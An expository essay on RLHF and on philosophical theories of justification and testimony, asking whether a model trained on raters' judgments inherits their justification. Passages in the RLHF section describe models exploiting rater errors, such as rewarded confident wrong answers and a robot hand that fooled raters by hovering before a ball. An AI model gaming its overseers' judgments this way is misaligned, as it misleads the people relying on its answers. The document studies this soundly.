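# When a Model's Reliability, Learned from Human Raters, Counts as Justified

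## How raters' judgments train a model, and what it means for reliability to be justified

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's judgments of its outputs. Developers use it mainly on large language models, the systems behind chatbots, which are first trained to predict how a text continues. People called raters compare the model's answers, and training then makes the model more likely to give the kind of answer they preferred. The method became widely known through ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in 2022. If the raters are good judges of what is true, a model trained this way may give true answers more often. Whether that makes it reasonable to believe the answers is a question for epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge and justified belief. It resembles the older question of what a hearer gains by believing the testimony of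 a speaker who knows.

### From comparisons to a trained model

Suppose a person asks a chatbot whether it is safe to combine two drugs, and the model produces two answers. According to answer A, which is short and confident, the combination is safe at ordinary doses. According to answer B, one drug can build up to a harmful level because the other slows its clearance from the body, and the person should talk to a pharmacist first. B is right, but eight of ten raters without medical training prefer A.

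*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) divides training on raters' judgments into a few steps. Raters rank outputs by some criterion, such as how harmful they are. Where several raters have judged the same outputs, developers combine the judgments, for instance by majority rule. They then fit a reward model, a second model that gives any new output a score meant to match how the raters would judge it. Finally, they adjust the language model to produce high-scoring outputs more often. The amount of data can be modest. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) reports that InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model whose recipe others copied, used about 10,000 examples of instruction-following, then comparisons on 33,000 prompts for the reward model, then 31,000 prompts for the final stage.

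The usual reward model rests on the Bradley-Terry model of preference. It assigns each answer a score $r$ and makes the probability that a rater prefers A to B depend only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

Fitting the reward model means choosing scores that make the raters' choices as probable as possible. For each comparison, the developer computes a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's choice, and adjusts the model to lower the average penalty. If the drug comparison stood alone, with eight votes to two, the best fit would give a 0.8 probability that a rater chooses A, which corresponds to a score gap of ln 4, or about 1.39, in favour of A. If the developer had first reduced the ten votes to one majority verdict, the data would no longer include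 the two dissenting votes, and fitting this pair alone would widen the gap without limit. In practice, the developer fits the model to many thousands of comparisons at once, so its score for an answer about drugs also depends on what raters liked in answers about tax or cooking.

This calculation doesn't depend on which answer is correct, so the scores would be the same if A were right and B wrong. Lambert points out that the chosen answer is often merely better than the alternative shown, and that both may be false. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, states more generally that the score represents whatever aspects of an answer the rater was using.

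The last step pits the score against a restraint. The developer looks for a policy $\pi$, meaning a way of answering prompts, that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Here $r(x,y)$ is the reward model's score for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the new policy has moved from the model's earlier behaviour, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. A large $\beta$ keeps the model close to where it started. Suppose the model was at first equally likely to give A or B. At the optimum, the odds of A over B are $e^{1.39/\beta}$, which is about four to one when $\beta$ is 1 and sixteen to one when $\beta$ is 0.5. So the trained model can favour A more heavily than the raters did, and strong optimisation may also exploit the raters' errors.

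Some variants drop parts of this process. Direct Preference Optimization adjusts the language model directly on the comparisons, without fitting a separate reward model. Other methods replace the human rater. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced, people write a list of principles and a language model decides which of two answers fits them better. Generative reward models, like those that *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) describes, write a critique of an answer before scoring it. Replacing human raters is attractive partly because of the price. Lambert puts one human comparison at a dollar or more and one AI comparison at less than a cent. His rule of thumb is that human preference data have high noise and low bias, and AI preference data the reverse. This difference matters for reliability because noise averages out over many raters and bias does not. But the rule is loose, since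 eight lay raters who are all swayed by the same confident tone share a bias that averaging won't remove.

RLHF is now one part of a longer training process. For mathematics and programming, developers also train models against automatic checks of whether the answer is right, and raters' preferences have more influence on style and on qualities that are hard to specify. But a free-text question about two drugs has no ready-made check, so someone who knows the answer has to supply one.

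### What the raters are there to do

The eight raters knew no medicine, and whether that matters depends on why the developer asked for their judgments. Coyne distinguishes three roles for raters, which developers rarely name and often mix.

Raters play the role Coyne calls extension when they stand in for designers who don't have time to judge every case. The correct judgment is the one the designers would have made, so designers who disagree with a rater have no reason to defer to the rater. InstructGPT is a clear example, because its developers wrote that "we are aligning to our preferences" and, when choosing raters, counted it against applicants if their judgments matched the developers' less than 75% of the time.

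When raters have authority, their decision settles a matter because of who they are. For example, a randomly chosen, representative group might decide, much as a small legislature would, whether a chatbot should take a position on a disputed election. The designers would have to follow that decision even if they thought it unwise.

Raters who serve as evidence give designers a reason to believe something, either about a community, such as whether people in it find a phrase offensive, or about facts that don't depend on what anyone thinks. Coyne puts the question of whether a model has given the correct medication dosage in the second category, and the example of the two drugs belongs there too.

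The question of whether a model inherits justification from its raters arises chiefly when the raters provide evidence about facts. Raters who only extend the designers' judgment succeed by matching it, and the designers can check the match directly. (If the designers want raters to track a fact, as Coyne allows, the raters are in effect providing evidence again.) When raters have authority, the question is whether the group was fairly chosen. When they report on their community's standards, they need no credentials, because they are a sample of what the developer wants to measure. In the case of the two drugs, however, all ten raters could answer sincerely, agree with one another, represent the public perfectly and still be wrong.

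Coyne recommends that raters who serve as evidence about facts have expertise in the domain, but uses them as evidence on dosage because designers have no epistemic advantage over them. That is a reason for designers not to overrule the raters, but it doesn't support thinking that the raters know the correct dosage. In the drug case neither group knows it, and using the raters as evidence does not give them that knowledge.

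It is also somewhat unclear what the eight raters were judging. Raters for InstructGPT had instructions to make sure outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and Coyne objects that a rater cannot tell from these instructions whose standard to apply. Some of the eight may have thought A was true, while others may have found it clearer and had no opinion about the drugs.

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, offer a way to say exactly where such feedback goes wrong. They describe an output by its features $\omega$, one of which might be correctness. Let $\lambda_\omega$ be the degree to which the output really has a feature, $\epsilon_\omega$ the degree to which the rater believes it does, and $R_\omega$ how much the rater values it. Then the output's worth by the rater's own values, and the score that the rater in fact gives, are

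$$G = \sum_\omega \lambda_\omega R_\omega \qquad\text{and}\qquad G_O = \sum_\omega \epsilon_\omega R_\omega$$

The values are the same in both sums. A rater who cares about correctness above everything will still reward answer A if A looks correct. Lang and Forré recall an early experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. The raters, who watched it on video, wanted to reward successful grasps, but they sometimes rewarded the hand when it was merely in front of the ball because they mistook this for a grasp.

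Others have given plausible accounts of how this happens with text. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a rater may reward confidence when the answer is wrong. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (González Barman, Lohse and de Regt, 2024) warns that raters may prefer simple answers to scientific questions over adequate ones. In *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, Reynolds (2026) predicts that training on ratings should make a model better at conversation almost everywhere, but should make its answers more accurate mainly where raters have evidence about the matter. Elsewhere, the model may instead closely track what raters approve of. Reynolds derives this prediction from a theory and does not test it, but it is specific enough to test.

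### Reliability, justification and knowledge

Reliability is the share of a model's answers that are right on a stated kind of question under stated conditions. Both qualifications are needed. A model might be right on 95% of all medical questions but on 60% of those about interactions between newly approved drugs. A person about to take two such drugs should care about the 60% figure.

A belief is justified when it is reasonable or well founded. A lucky guess can be true without being justified. The philosopher Edmund Gettier showed in 1963 that a belief can be both true and justified without being knowledge. Suppose a nurse reads in a trusted handbook that two drugs are safe together. The printer has mistakenly given them the entry for a different pair, but they happen to be safe together as well. The nurse's belief is true and justified, but most philosophers would deny that it is knowledge.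 Justification is a more useful notion than knowledge for asking what a model inherits from its raters, because a belief can be justified and still turn out false.

Philosophers disagree about how reliability relates to justification. The best-known view on one side is process reliabilism, which Alvin Goldman proposed in 1979. It holds, roughly, that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. Perception and careful reasoning usually lead to true beliefs, while wishful thinking and guesswork often do not, and on this view that difference in success explains the difference in justification. The believer doesn't have to be able to say anything about the process. Goldman left the required success rate vague, though it has to be well above one half.

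The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) describes a condition Goldman added for beliefs that people infer from other beliefs. Such a belief is justified if the beliefs it was inferred from are justified and the inference is conditionally reliable, meaning that it mostly leads from truths to truths. Good reasoning from an unjustified belief does not justify the conclusion. RLHF is similar in that even a training procedure that reproduces raters' judgments perfectly is only as good as those judgments. But applying Goldman's condition to RLHF needs an argument, because he was writing about beliefs in a single mind, and fitting a reward model is not obviously a case of inferring one belief from others. If the condition did apply, reproducing raters' judgments perfectly could not by itself supply justification that the raters lacked.

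The opposing view, internalism, holds that a belief is justified only if the believer has access to the reasons that make it likely to be true. Internalists often cite a case from Laurence BonJour. Norman has a perfectly reliable power of clairvoyance, but no evidence that he has it or that such a power is possible. Through it, he comes to believe that the President is in New York. The belief is true, but it still seems unreasonable for him to hold it. Someone who believes everything a chatbot produces, with no idea how often it is right, is in much the same position, however reliable the chatbot is.

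Reliabilists have several replies. One is that people judge a belief by whether the process behind it resembles processes they already count as reliable, and clairvoyance resembles ones they count as unreliable. Another is that Norman's belief is justified at first but loses its justification because he ought to doubt it. Reliabilists also face the opposite objection, that a belief can be justified even if the process behind it is unreliable. If a demon deceived people with perceptions exactly like ours, almost all their beliefs would be false, yet they would seem to reason as well as anyone could. A rater who relies on an error in a respected reference work is in a milder, everyday version of their position, since the rater's belief is reasonable but false.

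*The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (2025) sides with the internalists, arguing that reflective knowledge can explain how human knowledge accumulates and that reliability alone cannot. This is a reason to want someone in a community to know the arguments, but a weaker reason to require it of everyone, since hardly anyone who trusts a thermometer could explain why it works.

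Reliabilism also faces the generality problem, which applies directly to AI models. We can describe the process behind any belief broadly or narrowly, and each description has its own success rate. When Smith sees a maple tree through the window on a sunny afternoon, we could say his belief came from perception, from vision, or from seeing a maple in good light. Similarly, we could say answer A came from "a language model answering a question" or from "a language model answering a drug question after training by lay raters". Philosophers have not agreed on a rule for choosing between such descriptions, but someone who says a model is reliable can at least specify which kind of question and which conditions they mean.

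Both camps accept that later information can take justification away. Suppose Alice sees a vase that looks red in what seems to be good light, and believes that it is red. A friend then tells her that it is a white vase under a red lamp. Even if the friend is mistaken, Alice is no longer justified in believing that the vase is red just because it looks red. Philosophers call such information a defeater.

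### The model, the developer and the user

To ask whether reliability is justified is ambiguous until one says whose belief is at stake. There are three candidates.

One thing that might be justified is the model's own answer. Goldman's principles apply to beliefs, so they cover the answer only if the model believes it. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that language models have no beliefs, because they have no internal mechanism for forming, holding or revising them and only distinguish more likely continuations from less likely ones. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) defends ascribing mental states to language models in a modest sense, much as people ascribe beliefs to animals without supposing that those beliefs are just like ours.

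Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, ran an experiment that bears on this dispute. They gave models 500 cases in each of three domains: whether to test a patient for chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf is the werewolf, and which way a social science experiment came out. They asked for 16 different outputs per case, including probabilities, plain decisions and bets at stated odds. They then inferred a single number for each case from some of the outputs, read it as the model's degree of belief, and used it to predict the others. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked outputs correctly about 80 to 95% of the time, where chance would be 50%. Weaker models did much worse. So it is useful to describe strong models as having beliefs, at least about yes-or-no matters like these. Smolin and Wilder leave open whether usefulness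 settles the philosophical question. Their main test measures consistency rather than accuracy, so a model that was consistently wrong about every pair of drugs could pass it. Even if models have no beliefs, their answers can be reliable, as a thermometer's readings are.

Another candidate is the developer's belief that the model is reliable. This is a general claim about many answers, so it needs general evidence. In *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2025) argues that people can be justified in believing an algorithm's output without seeing how it works inside, provided that the algorithm is reliable and that its makers built and maintained it by methods that confer reliability, such as formal checks, expert competence and sound scientific practice. Durán does not consider high measured accuracy enough, and gives the example of a 2016 system by Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang that sorted more than 1,850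 identity photographs into criminals and non-criminals and matched the labels about 95% of the time. When the researchers retrained it on random labels, it failed, as it should. Durán concludes that they still had no justification for believing that anyone was a criminal on the basis of a face. A developer can make a similar mistake with a reward model. If it predicts 95% of raters' choices on comparisons it has never seen, the developer has learned a lot about the raters but does not yet have evidence about drugs.

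The third candidate is a user's belief in one particular answer. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026), which builds on Durán's view, holds that the reliability of a computational process gives a user reasons to treat its outputs as fit to act on, though further information can defeat those reasons. Few users know who the raters were or what tests the developer ran. A developer with thorough test results may therefore be justified in believing that the model is reliable on drug interactions, while a user who has never heard of the tests is in Norman's position. Conversely, a user who has a pharmacist confirm answer B is justified in believing it, whatever the developer knows.

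The same information can give the developer and the user reasons to do different things. Suppose the raters who compared answers about drugs turn out to have had no medical training. The developer then has a reason to test the model on drug interactions against something other than those raters' opinions. The model might pass, since it also learned from medical texts before any rater saw it. For a user who has just read answer A and has nothing else to go on, the information is a defeater, and it would be sensible to ask a pharmacist before taking the second pill.

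## What a hearer takes over from a speaker

A customer who asks a pharmacist about the two drugs and believes the answer is relying on testimony. Philosophers use this word for any telling from which a hearer might learn something, not just for what witnesses say in court. The pharmacist may have read the clinical trials or may be remembering a lecture from twenty years ago, and the customer usually doesn't know which. Even so, it seems that the customer can come to know that the combination is dangerous. Philosophers disagree about how this happens. Perhaps the pharmacist's knowledge simply passes to the customer, or the customer reasons that pharmacists are usually right about such things, or the customer is entitled to believe the answer because the pharmacist has vouched for it.

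### Whether knowledge passes from speaker to hearer

According to the transmission view, testimony spreads knowledge that somebody already has. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* divides the view into two claims. The necessity claim is that a hearer can know something on the basis of a speaker's testimony only if the speaker knows it. The sufficiency claim is that a hearer knows something if the speaker knows it and the hearer believes it on the basis of the speaker's testimony and has no undefeated defeaters. A defeater is undefeated when nothing has cancelled it. If a friend tells the customer that the man behind the counter is an actor, the customer has a defeater, but the friend cancels it by admitting to joking.

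*Testimonial Authority and Knowledge Transmission* (Jäger and Shackel, 2025) traces the idea to J. L. Austin and to Michael Welbourne, who wrote in 1979 of knowledge passing down a chain of authorities. Tyler Burge compares understanding a speaker with remembering a step in a proof. A mathematician on the fortieth line relies on memory for the third, but memory only keeps the earlier result available, without adding a premise. Malmgren explains in *Is There A Priori Knowledge by Testimony?* that Burge considers both processes "purely preservative", meaning that they add nothing to the justification. The comparison with memory also often motivates the necessity claim, since nobody can know something by remembering it if they never knew it before.

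Robert Audi accepts the necessity claim for knowledge but not for justification. On his view, a pharmacist who guesses correctly can't give the customer knowledge, but the customer may still be justified in believing what the pharmacist says. So an argument about whether knowledge passes from speaker to hearer doesn't by itself settle whether justification does.

### Lackey's counterexamples

Three cases in Jennifer Lackey's book *Learning from Words* (2008) have shaped the debate since. She uses two against the necessity claim and one against the sufficiency claim.

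The best-known case is the creationist teacher. Stella, who teaches nine-year-olds, believes in creationism on faith. She admits that the scientific evidence is overwhelmingly against it, and she doesn't think she should impose her faith on her pupils. So she prepares her lesson carefully from reliable books and tells the class that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*. The pupils believe her. Stella doesn't know that humans evolved, because knowing something requires believing it, but it is hard to deny that her pupils now know it. If they do, hearers can gain knowledge from a speaker who lacks it, and the necessity claim is false.

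Jäger and Shackel report Christoph Kelp's objection that Stella does believe in evolution, whatever she tells herself. Kelp points out that on some accounts, a person who fully appreciates sufficient evidence for something thereby believes it. This defends the necessity claim only for people who accept such an account, and people do seem able to recognize what the evidence supports and still refuse to believe it.

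Paul Faulkner gives up the original claim and defends a weaker one, that somebody earlier in the chain must have known. The biologists who wrote Stella's library books knew that humans evolved, and she passed on what they knew. Carter and Nickel answer in *On Testimony and Transmission* with a case in which nobody earlier in the chain believes the result. Three physicists share a religious doctrine that the existence of a certain particle would refute. One of them sets out to show that the particle can't be found, finds it, and sends the result to *Nature*. The other two referee the paper, repeat the experiment and confirm it. None of the three gives up the doctrine, so none believes that the particle exists. Stella, who shares their faith, then teaches the result to a high school physics class, and her students seem to learn that the particle exists.

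Audi raises a different objection. If the pupils rely on Stella's word alone, they don't know, because she would have taught whatever the school required. If they also rely on the school to allow only truths into its lessons, they may know, but not purely by testimony. Carter and Nickel respond that the physics class in their example is an elective in which Stella chooses the material. They add that by Audi's standard almost nothing people learn in classrooms would count as testimonial knowledge, although classroom learning is the standard example of it. This second point seems right, because nearly everyone who learns from a teacher has some background confidence in schools.

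Burge changed his position in response to cases like these, writing in 2013 that the students' knowledge can belong collectively to the chain that leads to them, even when no single member has it, much as no single mathematician may have full control of a very long proof. Carter and Nickel worry that this is dogmatic. An instrument that displays its readings in English can give its users knowledge, and nobody insists that the instrument must know anything. The physicists did do competent work, however, and the students would have learned nothing without it, so competent work somewhere in the chain is a more plausible requirement than knowledge in any one mind.

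Lackey's persistent believer case also challenges the necessity claim. An eye doctor tells Persia that her eye drops will make her vision unreliable for three hours. The doctor is usually right, but this time the drops have no such effect. Persia has no reason to doubt the warning but ignores it. She sees a badger in the car park and later tells her friend Fred. The warning is an undefeated defeater for Persia, so she neither knows nor is justified in believing that there was a badger. Fred has never heard about the drops and has good reason to trust her, and he does seem to know. No earlier speaker could have supplied this knowledge, because the chain starts with Persia. The case also bears on justification, since Fred appears justified in believing something that Persia was not.

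*In Defence of Transmission* (2015) treats this as the most powerful objection to transmission theories, and answers it by adding a condition about what hearers presume when they believe a speaker. A defender could also distinguish between the support that Persia's eyesight gives her belief and her right to rely on it. Her eyes were working well, so her belief had that support, and the doctor's warning only made it unreasonable for her to rely on it. Fred could then receive the support without the warning. This reading is plausible, but a defender who adopts it concedes that the hearer can end up better off than the speaker.

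The case of the compulsively trusting hearer is meant as a counterexample to the sufficiency claim. Quinn is so infatuated with Kevin that he believes everything Kevin says, however outrageous. Kevin knows he is about to move to Brooklyn and tells Quinn, who has no evidence against it. But Quinn would have believed him even with massive evidence that he was lying or joking, so Quinn does not seem to know. The natural repair is to require that the hearer would notice and respond to signs of falsehood. This requirement rules out Quinn's case, but it makes the speaker's knowledge only part of what the hearer needs.

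Jäger and Shackel reach a similar conclusion without relying on intuitions about unusual people. They treat belief as a matter of degree, and assume that knowing something requires at least some threshold of confidence. Let $h$ be the claim and $e$ the event that the speaker asserts it. By Bayes' theorem, the hearer's confidence in $h$ after hearing the speaker should be

$$P(h \mid e) = \frac{1}{1+bx}, \qquad b=\frac{P(\neg h)}{P(h)}, \qquad x=\frac{P(e \mid \neg h)}{P(e \mid h)}$$

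Here $b$ is the hearer's prior odds against the claim, and $x$ is the probability that the speaker would assert the claim if it were false, divided by the probability that they would assert it if it were true. So $x$ is small for a speaker whom the hearer trusts. For simplicity, Jäger and Shackel assume that the hearer learns the speaker's confidence $q$ and treats it as the speaker's chance of being right, which gives $x = (1-q)/q$.

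If the threshold for knowledge is 0.8, a speaker can know a claim with confidence 0.9 and still fail to pass that knowledge on. When the hearer starts out thinking the claim five times as likely to be false as true, $b$ is 5, $x$ is 1/9, and the hearer ends up with a confidence of about 0.64, which is too low for knowledge. The speaker would have needed a confidence of at least 20/21, or about 0.95, to bring this hearer to the threshold. So the speaker's knowledge is not sufficient for the hearer's. A hearer this doubtful need not have a defeater. Jäger and Shackel point out that most people have no evidence against the physicist's claim that glass is mostly empty space. They just find it very unlikely, because glass seems solid.

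The argument against necessity uses a speaker with confidence 0.6 and a hearer who already has confidence 8/11, or about 0.73, both below the threshold. Here $b$ is 3/8 and $x$ is 2/3, so the hearer's confidence rises to exactly 0.8, and if the other conditions for knowledge hold, the hearer knows something that the speaker did not. This argument is less convincing than the one against sufficiency. A transmission theorist can say that the hearer's knowledge rests partly on what the hearer already had, and so isn't purely testimonial. The calculation also works only if the two people have separate grounds. If both had read the same newspaper article, the speaker's agreement would add little or nothing.

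Lackey concludes from her own cases that philosophers have focused too much on speakers' beliefs, which matter much less than the reliability of what speakers say. In his review of her book, also titled *Learning from Words*, Zimmerman (2008) accepts that the pupils learn from Stella but rejects this conclusion. He points out that if the pupils discovered why Stella does not believe what she teaches, some of them might come to share her attitude. He also notes that liars and flatterers vastly outnumber people like Stella, who teach truths they don't believe. So it is sensible for a hearer to care what a speaker believes. But this is compatible with a weaker version of Lackey's view, on which belief matters because it is usually a good sign of reliability.

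### Taking over the speaker's evidence

The transmission view concerns whether the hearer gains knowledge, and leaves open what the hearer's belief rests on. Burge, David Owens and others have defended the inheritance view, on which the hearer's belief rests on whatever evidence justifies the speaker's. If a mathematician proves a theorem and tells a friend that it is true, the friend's belief rests on the proof, even if the friend couldn't understand any of it. In the same way, the customer's belief about the drugs would rest on clinical trials the customer has never heard of.

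This would explain why the quality of the speaker's evidence matters. Two customers may hear the same sentence in the same confident tone, yet one may have a much better founded belief because her pharmacist had read the trials, while the other's had heard a rumour. But Persia's case is a problem for this view too. Her total evidence, which included the doctor's warning, did not justify her belief, so she had no justification for Fred to inherit.

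In *The Transmission View of Testimony and the Problem of Conflicting Justification* (2018), Leonard raises a different objection, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates with two detectives investigating the theft of a curry from a restaurant. Dell has excellent evidence that Steph stole it alone, and Doris has excellent evidence that Seth did. Each tells you only that there was exactly one thief. You seem clearly justified in believing this, since two competent detectives agree. But if you had inherited their evidence, it would point to two different people and wouldn't justify believing that there was only one thief.

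The strength of this objection depends on details the story leaves out. If each detective had separate evidence about the number of thieves, such as a single set of footprints, their combined evidence might still support the conclusion that there was only one. The objection is stronger if each detective identified a suspect and inferred from that that there was one thief. Dell might have found only Steph's fingerprints in the kitchen, while Doris found a receipt showing that Seth sold the curry. Anyone who had both pieces of evidence would wonder whether Steph and Seth were working together. You don't, because you have only the detectives' word, which it is reasonable for you to rely on.

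Peet and Pitcovski argue in *Lost in Transmission* that a hearer sometimes can't reasonably act as the speaker could, even when their practical circumstances are the same. For example, a pharmacist who has studied the trials might reasonably take both drugs without checking again, while a customer who has heard one sentence about them might be wiser to read the leaflet first. This is a problem for the idea that hearers literally take over the speaker's position. Many philosophers think that what a person may reasonably do depends on their evidence or knowledge and their practical circumstances, such as what is at stake, so a hearer who shared both with the speaker should be able to act the same way.

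These objections are strongest against the claim that inheritance is the only way testimony can justify a belief. The doctoral thesis *The Nature of Testimonial Justification* defends a weaker claim. It distinguishes three explanations of how testimony can justify a belief: the hearer infers the claim from the fact that the speaker made it, the process that produced the belief is reliable, or the speaker's own justification comes to support the hearer's belief. It argues that the first two are incomplete without the third. Someone who accepts this can still say that, in the detective case, your evidence that detectives are usually right justifies your belief in the ordinary way.

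### What the hearer needs to bring

Reductionists hold that testimony is not a basic source of justification. On their view, a hearer is justified in believing a speaker only if the hearer has positive reasons to think the testimony reliable and no undefeated defeaters. Those reasons must not ultimately rest on testimony, so the hearer's justification reduces to perception, memory and inference. For example, the customer hears the pharmacist speak, remembers that such people have been right in the past, and infers that this one probably is too. The view goes back at least to David Hume.

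According to global reductionism, the hearer needs reasons to believe that testimony in general is reliable. Critics object that nobody could collect such reasons without going in a circle. A hearer might check Alice's word by asking Bill, and Bill's by asking Carly. If the hearer then checks Carly's word against Alice's, he has assumed what needed support, and if he checks it against a fourth person's, the search never ends. He could instead investigate the facts directly, but few people could confirm more than a tiny fraction of what they have heard about history, medicine or biology. It is also unclear whether "testimony in general" is a useful category, since people are very reliable about which music they like and much less so about politics.

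Local reductionism avoids these difficulties by requiring only that the hearer have reasons to trust this speaker, on this subject, on this occasion. If a friend has told you several times about getting a new pet, and each time you visited and saw it, you have a track record that doesn't depend on anyone else's word. But this works best for things that hearers can see for themselves. The customer can't observe one drug slowing the clearance of another. Pharmacists' degrees and licences might give the customer good reason to trust them, but the customer has learned mostly from other people how well these indicate expertise. The problem is harder when two experts disagree.

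Local reductionism also seems to demand too much of some hearers. A three-year-old has not lived long enough to establish that her parents are reliable, yet she surely learns from them. A traveller who asks a stranger for directions knows almost nothing about that stranger but still seems justified in believing the answer. Some philosophers add that, according to psychological research, people are poor at noticing when a speaker is lying or mistaken, although others dispute this reading of the evidence. Reductionists reply that the traveller does know something about the situation, including that residents usually know their way around and have little to gain by misleading tourists.

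Non-reductionists think hearers have a presumptive right to believe what people tell them, without positive reasons, unless they have an undefeated defeater. Thomas Reid argued that whatever reason we have for treating perception as a basic source of justification, we have a similar one for testimony, since people naturally tend to speak truthfully and to believe what others say. Burge defends a version called the Acceptance Principle. As Graham (2018) roughly states it in *Sincerity and the Reliability of Testimony*, a person may accept an intelligible claim that somebody presents as true unless there are stronger reasons not to. Burge thinks this principle has a justification independent of experience, though Graham has doubts about his argument.

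The usual objection to the presumptive right is that it allows gullibility. Someone who reads an anonymous blogger's claim may have no particular reason to doubt it, and so on this view would be justified in believing it. In Lackey's example, you are on your way home when you see aliens drop a notebook. It appears to be in English, and it records that hungry tigers have eaten some of their friends. You have no evidence that aliens lie or that their words mean something else, but you also have none that they tell the truth, and it would be odd simply to believe the notebook. Some non-reductionists require hearers to stay on the lookout for defeaters, and most adults know enough about anonymous blogs to be wary of them. This requirement helps less with the aliens, because nobody knows anything about them.

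Hybrid views combine what is plausible on both sides. Elizabeth Fricker has proposed that adults need positive reasons to trust a speaker but young children do not. Lackey holds that the hearer needs some non-testimonial reason to trust the speaker, but that this reason can be much weaker than reductionists demand because the speaker must also be reliable.

Lackey's argument for the second requirement involves a man whose friend Helen, who is normally reliable, mistakenly recommends Lucy as an expert on birds. Lucy then tells him that albatrosses have the largest wingspan of any wild bird. Lackey holds that he isn't justified in believing her, despite his excellent reasons. Zimmerman objects that this stretches the word "justified", since the man has done nothing wrong and most people in his position would have trusted Lucy too. Their disagreement repeats the one between reliabilists and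 internalists.

Reliabilists about testimony also have to decide whose reliability counts. Sanford Goldberg imagines Wilma, who hears from Fred, a friend with an excellent record, that Barney has been at a conference all day. In one version Fred knows this, and in the other he makes it up and it happens to be true. Wilma listens equally carefully both times but seems to know only in the first version, which suggests that what goes on in the speaker matters as well. But suppose you hear one traffic report from Rebecca, who is reliable, and another from Umar, who is not, and you have no way to tell them apart. It seems strange that you would be justified in believing only Rebecca. One can respect both intuitions by saying that you are equally reasonable in trusting each of them, but that only Rebecca can give you knowledge.

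### Taking someone's word

Defenders of the assurance view think a speaker does something important for a hearer that a good instrument does not. When the pharmacist tells the customer that the combination is dangerous, she takes responsibility for the truth of what she says. In *Getting Told and Being Believed*, Richard Moran argues that this gives the customer a different kind of reason from ordinary evidence. A fingerprint is evidence that somebody was in a room whether or not they meant to leave it, but an assurance counts as a reason only because the speaker intends it to.

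Hinchman (2005), in *Telling as Inviting to Trust*, argues that a speaker who tells a hearer something intends the hearer to gain a right to believe it just by recognising this intention. If a woman tells a man that it is noon, and he treats her remark as giving him no reason to believe it, she may feel slighted. She would have less cause if he had only overheard her telling someone else, or if he had seen her bang her watch against a lamp-post and doubted the watch rather than her. Hinchman takes this difference as a sign that telling is an invitation to trust, which the hearer can accept or refuse.

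The view also explains why people often answer a challenge to something a friend told them by saying "she told me so" and leaving the friend to defend it. Nickel explains in *Assurance views of testimony* that defenders of the view regard this "buck-passing" as a sign that the speaker has taken over part of the burden of justification. They think reductionists can't account for it, since on the reductionist view hearers are responsible for how they use evidence.

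Lackey's best-known objection is about eavesdroppers. Your friend tells you that the ice cream shop is open, and Evelyn, whom neither of you has noticed, overhears. You and Evelyn know the same things about your friend and are equally good at judging what people say. Your friend assured only you, but it is hard to see how your belief could be better founded than hers. If your belief is no better founded, the assurance made no difference to justification.

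In *The epistemic significance of address* (2013), McMyler replies that only the person a speaker addresses may pass responsibility for justifying the claim back to the speaker. Krista Lawlor thinks bystanders have the same right to challenge the speaker. Nickel mentions some empirical evidence that people don't ordinarily grant eavesdroppers this right, but suggests the reason may be privacy, since it is rude to demand that someone justify a remark they made to somebody else. Even if McMyler is right, being addressed gives you someone to complain to if the shop is closed, but not necessarily better grounds for thinking it is open.

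*Retraction and Testimonial Justification* considers the eavesdropper case indecisive, partly because a defender could treat overhearing as a separate way of acquiring beliefs. It offers another objection. Speakers can take back what they said without calling it false or explaining why, and this cancels the responsibility they took on. If a hearer's belief can remain justified after that, the speaker's continuing responsibility can't be what justifies it. A pharmacist might say, "Forget I told you that, I'm not supposed to give advice over the phone." She no longer stands behind her statement, but she has given the customer no reason to think it untrue.

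A more basic problem is that accepting responsibility for a claim doesn't make it likely to be true. Liars and careless people give assurances too. Defenders therefore usually require the speaker to be sincere and knowledgeable, or the hearer to have good reason for trust, but then these conditions alone may be what justifies the hearer's belief. Nickel describes two ways assurance could still contribute. People who expect to be held to account tend to be more careful, and hearers know this. Speakers can also adjust to what a particular hearer needs. Nickel imagines Henrik, who has recently had food poisoning and wonders whether some leftovers are safe. A device that read Serena's thoughts could show him that she believes they are, but her standards may be lower than his. If she knows about his illness when she assures him that they are safe, she can take his standards into account. These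 benefits are real, but both work by making the hearer's belief more likely to be true, and an eavesdropper with the same needs could get them too.

Some people who learn from testimony may also be unable to meet Hinchman's conditions. The hearer has to recognise that the speaker intends the hearer to recognise something, and children usually can't think about other people's thoughts in this nested way until they are five or six, long after they start learning from what their parents tell them.

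The theories divide the work between speaker and hearer as follows.

| Theory | What the speaker must provide | What the hearer must provide |
|---|---|---|
| Transmission view | Knowledge of the claim; in the chain version, someone earlier may have it instead | Belief on the speaker's word, with no undefeated defeaters |
| Inheritance view | Evidence that justifies the speaker's own belief | Belief on the speaker's word |
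| Global reductionism | Only the statement | Non-testimonial reasons to think testimony generally reliable, and no undefeated defeaters |
| Local reductionism | Only the statement | Non-testimonial reasons to trust this speaker on this occasion, and no undefeated defeaters |
| Non-reductionism | A claim presented as true | No undefeated defeaters; in some versions, alertness to them |
| Lackey's hybrid view | Reliable statements | Some non-testimonial reason for trust, and no undefeated defeaters |
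| Testimonial reliabilism | In many versions, reliable statements | In many versions, reliability in judging what to believe |
| Assurance view | An assurance to this hearer, usually with sincerity and knowledge behind it | Recognition of the assurance, and trust in the speaker |

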